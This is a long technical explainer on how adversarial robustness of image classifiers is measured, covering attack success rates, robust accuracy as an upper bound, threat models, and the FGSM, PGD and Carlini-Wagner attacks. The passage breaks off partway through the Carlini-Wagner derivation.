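# Counting adversarial examples to measure the robustness of neural networks, and why the count is only an upper bound

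## Adversarial examples and the scores that count them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it, although its correct label hasn't changed. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and most measurements of robustness are experimental. Researchers run an attack, which is an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example near a given input, on a large set of test images and count how often it succeeds. The resulting percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which images were counted and how much the attack could change them.

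### Classifiers and their blind spots

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes one raw score for each class it knows. These raw scores are the logits. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts the logits into numbers that people read as probabilities. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 0 become roughly 88%, 12% and under 1%. The classifier gives the image $x$ the label $C(x)$, which is the class with the highest logit, so an attack succeeds once it raises any wrong class's logit above the correct class's.

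The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who treated the search as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network answer $l$, while every pixel stays in its legal range:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

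Solving this exactly is hard, so the team instead minimised a weighted sum, $c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r, l)$, where the loss shrinks as the network's output approaches the label $l$. They tried different weights $c$ to make the change as small as they could. For every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that looked almost the same as the original. They got AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, to classify a set of unrelated pictures as "ostrich".

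Nearly every image has adversarial examples close to it, but random changes rarely produce them, so finding them takes an attack. In one experiment on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about fifteen times as large made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

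### The threat model

A threat model states the rules for counting an altered image as a success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder, and how much harder depends on the label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which introduced three widely used attacks, therefore reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

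A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs, or use some knowledge of the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its algorithm secret.

The attacker's capability is usually a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to an input under a stated distance. Three distances are common:

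- L0 is the number of pixels that differ. Repainting ten pixels gives 10, however strongly each of them changes.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1, and so does shifting a hundred pixels by 0.1 each.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Shifting every pixel in the image by 0.1 gives 0.1.

None of these matches human perception well, but a small budget is supposed to guarantee that the true label survives the change, and it can be checked. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives 90% accuracy under L∞ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access, as a good example of a complete robustness claim. The 0.031 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

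### Searching with gradients

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts from the loss $L(x, y)$, which here grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry per pixel, and the sign of that entry shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel would raise the loss. The method computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

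$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

For a targeted attack, the plus becomes a minus and the target label replaces $y$, because the aim is to lower the loss for the target label.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude step works because networks behave almost linearly. Take a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The L∞ distance stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the shift grows with $n$, so in a picture with thousands of pixels, many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. For a linear classifier with two classes, this step does the most damage possible within the budget. At ε = 0.25, the error rate of their linear model for telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

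A deep network is not linear, and the gradient at $x$ describes the loss reliably only close to $x$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection back into the budget, which under L∞ means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. An earlier iterated form of the fast gradient sign method does nearly the same thing, starting from the clean image. The version of PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts from a random point inside the budget, and the user can restart it from several such points and keep the best result.

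Adversarial training uses the same search as a defence. At each stage of training, it attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a min-max problem, in which the attack maximises the loss over the allowed changes and training chooses the weights that minimise that maximum.

Their results from 2017 show how much measured robustness depends on the search for adversarial examples. They trained a network in this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Under attacks with the same L∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% with the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% with 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% with 20 steps of PGD. Each of these figures is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under a perfect search.

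### Three scores

Let $D$ be the test set, $T$ the part of it that the network classifies correctly before any attack, and $a(x)$ the image that the attack returns for $x$. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds. Most often the attacked images are those in $T$:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in T : C(a(x)) \neq y\}|}{|T|}$$

*SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on fooling radar image recognition, calls the same fraction the "fooling rate". Leaving out images that the network misclassified before the attack makes sense when measuring how good the attack is, because the attack didn't cause those errors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives this reason for computing the success rate only on correctly classified images while computing accuracy over the whole set.

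Measured robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack:

$$\text{RA} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in T : C(a(x)) = y\}|}{|D|}$$

One minus this number is the adversarial error. Goodfellow and colleagues reported their results as error rates: 89.4% for one MNIST network under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25, and 17.9% for a similar network after adversarial training. There is a small wrinkle in the definition. *PRBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, computes accuracy over every attacked image, including those that were wrong beforehand, so an image that the attack happens to push back to its correct label would count in the network's favour. The formula above rules that out. With it, the two scores are tied together by the clean accuracy, CA = |T|/|D|:

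$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{RA}}{\text{CA}}$$

The third score is the mean distance of the adversarial examples found. If $S$ is the set of images on which the attack succeeded,

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \|a(x) - x\|_p$$

A small mean distance suggests a fragile network, but the mean can mislead because it includes only the images on which the attack succeeds. Suppose one attack succeeds on 100 images at an average distance of 0.5. A second attack finds those same examples and another 100 at an average of 1.5. Its mean distance is 1.0, twice as large, even though it is the stronger attack. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) addressed this by defining two statistics: the share of inputs with an adversarial example within ε, and the average distance to the nearest one among those inputs. They considered the share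 usually more important. Others take the median distance over all attacked images, which avoids the problem as long as the attack succeeds on at least half of them.

Researchers also measure distance in different units. Szegedy and colleagues reported the root-mean-square change per pixel, and their 0.058 for one MNIST network corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6 over the 784 pixels. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) lists another variant that divides the length of each change by the length of the image.

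### Why a success rate needs a budget

With no limit on the change, an attack can swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a truck, and the success rate reaches 100% on any network that ever answers "truck". The original experiments of 2013 had no fixed limit. Accuracy fell to 0% on every network in the MNIST comparison, so only the distances distinguished them. Fooling a linear classifier with very strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) took an average change of 0.14 per pixel, compared with 0.062 for a weakly regularised one. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues advise reporting distance rather than success rate for attacks without a bound.

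A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which a classifier can label correctly only by luck. An earlier defence paper had nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, after testing with only the fast gradient sign method. That attack must have missed some very easy successes. At that budget the attacker can also erase the true label, so the test no longer concerns adversarial examples in the usual sense.

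Any single ε is somewhat arbitrary, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two networks. Plotting robust accuracy against ε avoids having to choose one, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that this curve should be the main tool of evaluation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticizes the lack of a common scale, since some papers report attack success at a fixed ε and others report a median distance. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports median distances for L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) and L2, and accuracies for L∞. For L∞, it sets ε separately for each network so that the best attack leaves about 50% accuracy. This is a sensible way to compare attacks on one network, but the resulting accuracies are not comparable across networks.

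### One experiment, several percentages

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. The network classifies 800 of them correctly, and the attack then fools it on 200 of those 800. After the attack, the network classifies 600 images correctly and 400 incorrectly, including the 200 it already got wrong before the attack.

| What the fraction counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images newly wrong, out of those right before the attack (attack success rate) | 200 / 800 | 25% |
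| Images wrong after the attack, out of all (adversarial error) | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Images still right, out of all (measured robust accuracy) | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Images still right, out of those right before the attack | 600 / 800 | 75% |

All four are correct descriptions of the same experiment, but papers use the same names for different rows. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) defines the untargeted attack success rate as the probability that an attacked scene gets any label but the true one. If all 1,000 images are attacked, that definition gives 40%, where the more common one gives 25%. Bastani and colleagues count an input as non-robust when its label *changes*, whether or not the original label was right. Their share would fall between 20% and 40% here, depending on how many of the 200 already misclassified images change label. Mean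 distance also depends on which images are included. Carlini and Wagner note that an image the network already gets wrong needs a change of zero, and including 200 zeros alongside the 200 real successes would halve the average.

The choice of score can change which network ranks higher. Suppose a second network classifies only 600 of the 1,000 images correctly, and the attack succeeds on 90 of those. Its attack success rate is 15%, better than the first network's 25%, but its robust accuracy is 51%, well below the first network's 60%. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case on CIFAR-10, comparing two of its own training methods, SCP and SPP. With one of the network designs tested, SCP has the higher robust accuracy (70.47% against 70.15%), but SPP has the lower attack success rate (14.35% against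 14.78%). This happens because the SCP network started with a higher clean accuracy and lost a larger share of it. The gaps are too small to put much weight on.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues attack their networks with adversarial examples made for other networks and compute robust accuracy over correctly classified images only. The results range from 90% to 95%. They are higher than 70% partly because these examples are a weaker attack and partly because misclassified images are left out of the denominator.

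Even with the same denominator, two robust accuracies don't show which network is more robust if the attack budgets differ. Wei and colleagues also list a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD that keeps 62.37% robust accuracy, while the PGD-trained network of 2017 kept 45.8%. The newer figure is for an L2 budget of 0.5, and the older one is for an L∞ budget of 8/255. Changing each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the newer budget.

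Attacks are no easier to rank than defences. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, lists published success rates of 92.2% for the Square attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM. Both rates are for untargeted attacks on the same type of network, Inception v3, trained on the same photo collection. But the two papers that reported them counted success under different threat models, so the rates don't show that ZO-ADMM is the stronger attack.

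## Why a count of successful attacks bounds robustness from one side only

A count of adversarial examples depends on the algorithm that searches for them. Bastani and colleagues ran three searches on LeNet, a small digit classifier, using the same 10,000 MNIST test images and the same L∞ budget of 20 brightness steps out of 255. The fast gradient sign method found a single adversarial example. The optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues found one for 1.32% of the images, and a new algorithm by Bastani's team found one for 7.15%. All three searches tested the same network, so the two lower counts must be too low, and the highest may be too low as well.

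### Frequency, severity and their estimators

To define what such a count estimates, Bastani and colleagues start from a single input $x_*$. They call a classifier $f$ $(x_*, \varepsilon)$-robust if every input within L∞ distance ε of $x_*$ gets the same label as $x_*$. The pointwise robustness is the smallest ε at which this fails:

$$\rho(f, x_*) = \inf\{\varepsilon \geq 0 : f \text{ is not } (x_*, \varepsilon)\text{-robust}\}$$

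This is the minimum adversarial distance, except that it uses the network's own label for the clean input as the reference instead of the true label, so a consistently wrong answer counts as robust.

The team calls the share of vulnerable inputs the adversarial frequency, $\phi$, and the average distance to their nearest adversarial examples the adversarial severity, $\mu$. Over the whole distribution $D$ of inputs, the definitions are:

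$$\phi(f, \varepsilon) = \Pr_{x_* \sim D}[\rho(f, x_*) \leq \varepsilon]$$

$$\mu(f, \varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x_* \sim D}[\rho(f, x_*) \mid \rho(f, x_*) \leq \varepsilon]$$

A smaller severity is worse because it means smaller changes are enough to fool the network. For LeNet, the team's algorithm gave a frequency of 7.15% and a severity of 12.4 brightness steps. For a larger CIFAR-10 network, it gave 61.5% and 2.82 steps, which means a much larger share of images was vulnerable, and to much smaller changes.

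The meaning of "severity" has since changed. In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) describe it as the expected minimum distance over all inputs, without using ε. For LeNet, that version would average over every test image instead of the about 7% used in the original.

Given a random sample $X$ of inputs, the estimators are an ordinary proportion and an ordinary mean:

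$$\hat\phi = \frac{|\{x_* \in X : \rho(f, x_*) \leq \varepsilon\}|}{|X|}$$

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_{x_* \in X,\ \rho(f, x_*) \leq \varepsilon} \rho(f, x_*)}{|\{x_* \in X : \rho(f, x_*) \leq \varepsilon\}|}$$

Both formulas require ρ, which nobody can compute for most networks of practical size. Bastani and colleagues expressed the exact problem as a system of constraints and found it intractable, so they replaced ρ with $\hat\rho$, the distance to the nearest adversarial example that their algorithm finds.

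The difference arises because the algorithm restricts its search. A network built from ReLU units (which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero) is exactly linear within a small region around each input. Inside that region, finding the nearest input with a different label is a linear program that takes about 1.5 seconds per image to solve for LeNet. The algorithm searches only this region and tries only the wrong label with the second-highest score. A closer adversarial example may lie outside the region or carry another label, so $\hat\rho \geq \rho$ for every input.

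### From one input to a test set

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check by measuring its distance from the original, running it through the network and reading the label, so a success proves that the network is vulnerable at that input. A failure shows only that the attack tried some of the allowed changes and none of them worked. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) also notes that when one attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed within the same perturbation budget.

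Trying more changes at random does not help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker needs only one. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate average behaviour, but finding the worst case requires a search, and a complete search usually takes too much computation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) gives this as the reason researchers still settle for an upper bound on robust accuracy, which stronger attacks tighten.

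The bound for a whole test set follows from the bound for one input. Let $v(x) = 1$ if an adversarial example exists within the budget around $x$, and $v(x) = 0$ if none does. Let $s_a(x) = 1$ if attack $a$ finds one, and 0 if it fails. Images that the network misclassifies without any attack count as 1 in both. An attack cannot find what does not exist, so

$$s_a(x) \leq v(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

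Averaging over the $n$ images in the test set keeps the inequality:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x s_a(x) \leq \frac{1}{n}\sum_x v(x)$$

The left side is the adversarial error measured with attack $a$, and the right side is the true adversarial error. Subtracting both from one reverses the inequality, so measured robust accuracy is at least as high as true robust accuracy. Bastani and colleagues use the same step to conclude from $\hat\rho \geq \rho$ that their estimated frequency can be too low but not too high.

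In the earlier example, the network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly before the attack and 600 after it. If 150 of those 600 have adversarial examples that the attack missed, true robust accuracy is 450 / 1,000, or 45%, rather than the measured 60%. A perfect attack would have had a success rate of 350 / 800, about 44%, compared with 200 / 800, or 25%, for the actual attack. The experiment does not distinguish the 150 vulnerable images from the 450 robust ones, so based on the count alone, true robust accuracy could be anything from 0% to 60%.

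For a single input, the distance that an attack finds is also an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance. The same is true of the average distance over a fixed set of inputs, if the attack succeeds on all of them. An estimate of severity can be too low or too high, because it averages only over inputs on which the attack succeeds. Suppose two inputs have minimum distances of 5 and 19, with a budget of 20, so that the true severity is 12. An attack that finds the nearest example for the first input and misses the second gives a severity of 5, which is too low. An attack that finds examples for both, at distances of 15 and 19, gives 17, which is too high.

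This happens in practice. Carlini and Wagner compared ways of setting up their search on MNIST, using the hardest target label for each image. The mean L2 distance was 2.93 for a version using softmax probabilities and 6.03 for the corresponding version using logits. The first mean is lower, but it covers only the 18% of attempts that succeeded, while the second version succeeded on all of them. Counting every failure at the full budget and averaging over all inputs would restore a one-sided bound. In the example with two inputs, that gives 12.5 and 17, both above the correct 12.

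### Upper bound or lower bound

Carlini and Wagner write that attacks demonstrate an upper bound on robustness, while Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, writes that they provide a lower bound on the error rate. These statements are equivalent because robust accuracy and adversarial error add up to one.

| Number from an attack | Effect of missed adversarial examples | What it bounds |
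|---|---|---|
| Measured robust accuracy | Too high | Upper bound on true robust accuracy |
| Measured adversarial error | Too low | Lower bound on true adversarial error |
| Attack success rate | Too low | Lower bound on the share of attacked images that are vulnerable |
| Adversarial frequency | Too low | Lower bound on the true frequency |
| Distance found for one input | Too large | Upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance |
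| Adversarial severity | Too high or too low | Nothing |

The wording matters most in papers that propose a defence, because a team that reports 60% robust accuracy usually wants readers to believe that the network keeps *at least* 60% whatever the attacker does. That is a lower bound on robustness, and establishing it takes a proof, not any number of failed attacks. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. They ask researchers to try as hard as they can to break their own defence, since a lower bound is only believable once serious attempts have failed.

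A researcher can check that an attack can succeed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes changing the defended network so that it is certain to have adversarial examples, then running the same attack again. If the attack finds none, its failures on the original network are little evidence that the network is robust. An attack that passes this test may still miss adversarial examples in the original network, because those may be harder to find.

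### Sampling error and attack weakness

So far the bound concerns 1,000 particular images. People usually care about all images of the same kind, and a random sample of 1,000 brings ordinary sampling error with it. If 600 images survive the attack, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the population is roughly

$$0.60 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{1000}} \approx 0.625$$

True robust accuracy in the population is therefore at most about 62.5%, at 95% confidence. Applying the same formula to the number of truly robust images among the 1,000 would give a valid upper limit. That number is unknown, but it is at most 600, and the limit rises with it, so the limit computed from 600 is at least as high and also valid. This holds even if the researchers tuned their attack on those same images.

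The data give no lower limit above zero for true robust accuracy. A standard two-sided interval around 60% runs from about 57% to 63%, but the 57% is a lower limit only for accuracy under this particular attack. A larger test set doesn't change that. With 10,000 images and the same 60%, the upper limit falls to about 60.8%. But if the attack misses adversarial examples on 15% of all images, true robust accuracy is 45%, and adding more images only brings the measured figure closer to 60%.

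Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, draw the contrast with ordinary machine learning. The loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data: it is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the errors average out. The loss under an attack, taken as an estimate of the worst-case loss, errs in one direction only. They define a network's *obscurity* to an attack as the difference:

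$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $f$ is the attack, $L$ is the expected worst-case loss within the budget, and $\hat{L}$ is the loss that the attack achieves. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, obscurity is the measured robust accuracy minus the true robust accuracy, which is 15 percentage points in the example.

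Nobody can compute obscurity directly without knowing $L$, but a second, stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that cleans up each image before classifying it. The defence kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photo collection, against adversarial examples made for the undefended network. When they ran PGD on the cleaning step and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. The first evaluation had overstated robustness by 75 points, far more than the 2.5 points of sampling error on 1,000 images.

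Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof of robustness, or certificate, covers only the specific inputs it was computed for. If a verifier determined exactly which of the 1,000 images have adversarial examples, the count would no longer depend on the strength of the attack, but it would still have sampling error.

### One attacker or all attackers

A researcher can defend the raw count as a measure of how one attack performs, not of the worst case. If the attack is completely fixed, including the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts, its success rate on a random sample of images is an unbiased estimate of its success rate on the population they came from. The confidence interval for that estimate is valid on both sides.

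In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the success rate of attacks on generative AI systems as an estimate of a population quantity. The researcher has to define that quantity by stating the attacker's goals, the criteria for success and the conditions of the attack. For attacks that paraphrase a text, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) distinguishes the "finite attackability" that an experiment can estimate from vulnerability to an unrestricted attacker. It recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure, and not treating them as evidence of robustness against the unrestricted attacker.

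A fixed attacker can also be realistic. Goodfellow notes that a real attacker may have little time, may not know the starting image in advance, or may lose access to a service after trying too many attacks on it. Against such an attacker, a network's accuracy may be higher than its measured robust accuracy.

This argument holds, but it makes the estimate apply much more narrowly. The estimate is unbiased only if the researchers choose the attack's settings without looking at its results on the test images. It also doesn't measure robustness against someone who runs the same attack for longer. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. A threat model leaves the choice of algorithm open, so a claim of "60% robust accuracy against white-box attacks within 8/255" covers every algorithm that obeys those limits,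 and the count gives only an upper bound on that accuracy. The fixed-attacker reading suits papers that compare attacks on a known network, but it seldom suits papers that propose defences, because a real attacker can choose a different attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish reliability, which concerns sampling variation, from validity, which concerns systematic mismeasurement. Confidence intervals and significance tests address only reliability. An interval of 57% to 63% may be reliable as a measurement of one attack but invalid as a measurement of robustness.

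### When the bound fails

The inequality $s_a(x) \leq v(x)$ holds only if every counted success is a real adversarial example. False successes lower the measured robust accuracy, possibly below the true value, so the measured value can no longer be treated as an upper or lower bound.

The simplest false success is an attack that changes the input by more than the budget allows. Carlini and colleagues consider a defence that claims to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5. Fooling it with L∞ changes of 0.1 may reveal something useful about it, but doesn't refute the claim, because such changes can exceed the L2 limit. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel MNIST image by 0.1, for example, gives an L2 distance of 2.8.

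Rounding causes a less obvious error in the count. Attacks treat pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. An adversarial example that only just crosses into the wrong class may cross back when saving rounds its pixel values. Bastani and colleagues required a margin between the two highest scores to prevent this. With the margin they chose for the older method, rounding still undid 8.3% of its adversarial examples on the MNIST training images. In the running example, the same share of the 200 successes would be about 17 images, so measured robust accuracy should be 61.7% instead of 60%. Carlini and Wagner round before counting. If rounding spoils an example, they change one pixel value at a time until it works again, and they report that this repair never failed.

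A success is also false if the attack changes the image's true label. Small budgets are supposed to prevent this, but they don't always. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes images deliberately altered to change the correct label, and 40 people judged whether it had changed. When the label has changed, a network that switches to the new one is right, but a count that still uses the old label records a successful attack.

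The problem arises in standard tests too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people misclassified about 10% of the images that L∞ attacks produced against its best CIFAR-10 network. In a set of 2,629 images, it judged 727 invalid because they no longer visibly showed the labelled class. About 39% of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning that most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others showed no clear object. As networks improve, such images probably make up more of the remaining successes, because fewer easy successes are left. If robustness is defined as keeping the original label everywhere within the budget, the count bounds it correctly, but some of the failures counted are not mistakes.

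Randomness in a network can inflate the count of successful attacks. Some defences resize or pad each image at random, so the same input can get different labels on different runs. Suppose a network misclassifies every image at random 10% of the time, whether or not the image has been altered. An attack that tries 50 altered versions of each image and stops at the first wrong answer will "succeed" on $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or about 99.5%, of the images. Yet each chosen version will fool the network only 10% of the time if it is submitted again. Goodfellow recommends choosing the version that does best on average over several runs. The final count should then use fresh runs, because the version with the best average may still have been lucky.

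### A network that learned one attack

Adversarial training makes the count harder to interpret, because researchers may use the same attack to train the network and to test it, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method. Bastani and colleagues objected that a network can overfit to an attack, just as it can to its training data. A network that has overfit in this way handles the adversarial examples that the attack finds, but others remain.

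They tested this on LeNet with their own linear program and with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which uses an optimisation routine called L-BFGS. With each algorithm, they generated adversarial examples for the training images, added these to the training set and continued training at a lower learning rate. They did this twice, then measured each network with both algorithms.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Frequency found by L-BFGS | Frequency found by the linear program |
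|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on linear-program examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

L-BFGS found 132 vulnerable images out of 10,000 before the network was retrained on L-BFGS examples and 99 afterwards, a drop of a quarter. The linear program found 715 before the same retraining and 697 afterwards, a change too small to mean much. The choice of algorithm also decides which of the two retrained networks looks more robust. The network retrained on L-BFGS examples has fewer vulnerable images than the other when L-BFGS is used to find them (0.99% against 1.12%), but many more when the linear program is used (6.97% against 5.03%).

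Bastani and colleagues conclude that their own retraining made LeNet more robust by both measures. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the large drop, from 7.15% to 5.03%, was measured with the same algorithm that supplied the training examples. Their objection to earlier work therefore applies here too. L-BFGS provides an independent check, but it shows an improvement of only 20 images out of 10,000. A third algorithm would have been a better test. There is stronger evidence for their other finding, that the network trained on L-BFGS examples still had hundreds of adversarial examples that L-BFGS did not find.

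Carlini and colleagues later gave the general advice not to test a network only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack is the strongest known. After that training, a different attack may be stronger against the network.

### Why two upper bounds do not rank two networks

Because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, the network with the higher measurement may be the less robust one. In the running example, the first network had a measured robust accuracy of 60% and the second had 51%. If the attack missed 150 vulnerable images on the first network and none on the second, their true robust accuracies are 45% and 51%, so the second is more robust.

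Using the same attack on both networks makes the comparison fairer, but the attack can still miss many adversarial examples on one network and very few on the other. Carlini and colleagues stress that no attack is the strongest against every network, and they advise running several attacks on each image and counting the network as fooled if any of them succeeds. This lowers both upper bounds as far as the available attacks allow, but either network may be less robust than its bound.

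Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how easily the order can change. They took more than 50 published networks and attacked them again with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Five of their CIFAR-10 results, in the order of the accuracy that the original papers had reported, are as follows:

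| Network from | Robust accuracy in the original paper | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | 58% | 53.42% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 57.4% | 54.92% |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 56.30% | 56.03% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 53.29% | 49.25% |
| Qin and colleagues | 52.81% | 52.84% |

AutoAttack reversed the order of the top three networks. The original papers had used different attacks, and the network that looked best had been tested with one that missed more adversarial examples. In the last row, the original evaluation was very slightly stronger than AutoAttack. Both figures are valid upper bounds on that network's robustness, so the lower one, 52.81%, is the tighter bound.

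The new order is more believable than the old one because AutoAttack is a stronger and more uniform test, but it is also based on upper bounds. To prove that the network from Alayrac and colleagues is more robust than the one from Rice and colleagues, someone would have to certify that it withstands every allowed change on more than 53.42% of the test images. This was out of reach in 2020, when Croce and Hein judged that defences with such proofs could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when large changes are allowed.

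## How the Carlini and Wagner attacks work

In 2016, the published attacks could fool ordinary networks, but Carlini and Wagner doubted they were strong enough to test a defence. To get tighter upper bounds on robustness, they built three attacks, one each for the L2, L0 and L∞ distances. All three look for the closest adversarial example instead of accepting any example inside a fixed budget, and they use far more computation per image than the fast gradient sign method. The L2 attack is the simplest, and the other two reuse most of its parts.

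### Turning the label into a number

For an image $x$ and a target label $t$, the attack looks for the smallest change δ that makes the network answer $t$:

$$\min_\delta D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $D$ is one of the three distances. With L2, this is the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013. The condition on the label is difficult because most small changes leave the label the same until it jumps to another class, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

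Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function $f$ that is positive while the network gives some other label and falls to zero once the target wins. In a talk on the paper, Carlini and Wagner introduced the idea with a simple choice, one minus the target's probability. That function reaches zero only when the network is completely certain of the target, which is more than a changed label requires. The function in their final attack uses the logits instead:

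$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$, so the inner difference is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. The constant κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the others, and is usually 0. Suppose the logits are 5 for the correct class, 2 for the target and 0 for a third class. Then $f = 3$. If a change to the image lowers the correct class to 4.5 and raises the target to 4, $f$ drops to 0.5. Once the target takes the lead, $f$ stays at 0 however large the lead becomes.

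The L2 attack then minimises a single sum of the squared distance and the weighted gap:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

### The weight c

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes failing to change the label. In the image above, the target trails by 3 logits. Suppose that closing the gap requires a squared distance of 0.5. Leaving the image alone then gives a loss of $3c$, and changing the label gives a loss of 0.5. At $c = 0.1$, leaving the image alone gives the lower loss, 0.3. At $c = 1$, its loss rises to 3, so changing the label gives the lower loss.

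The attack can also stop partway. Suppose the gap shrinks steadily as the image moves, so that after a fraction $s$ of the way the gap is $3(1-s)$ and the squared distance is $0.5s^2$. The total is

$$0.5s^2 + 3c(1-s)$$

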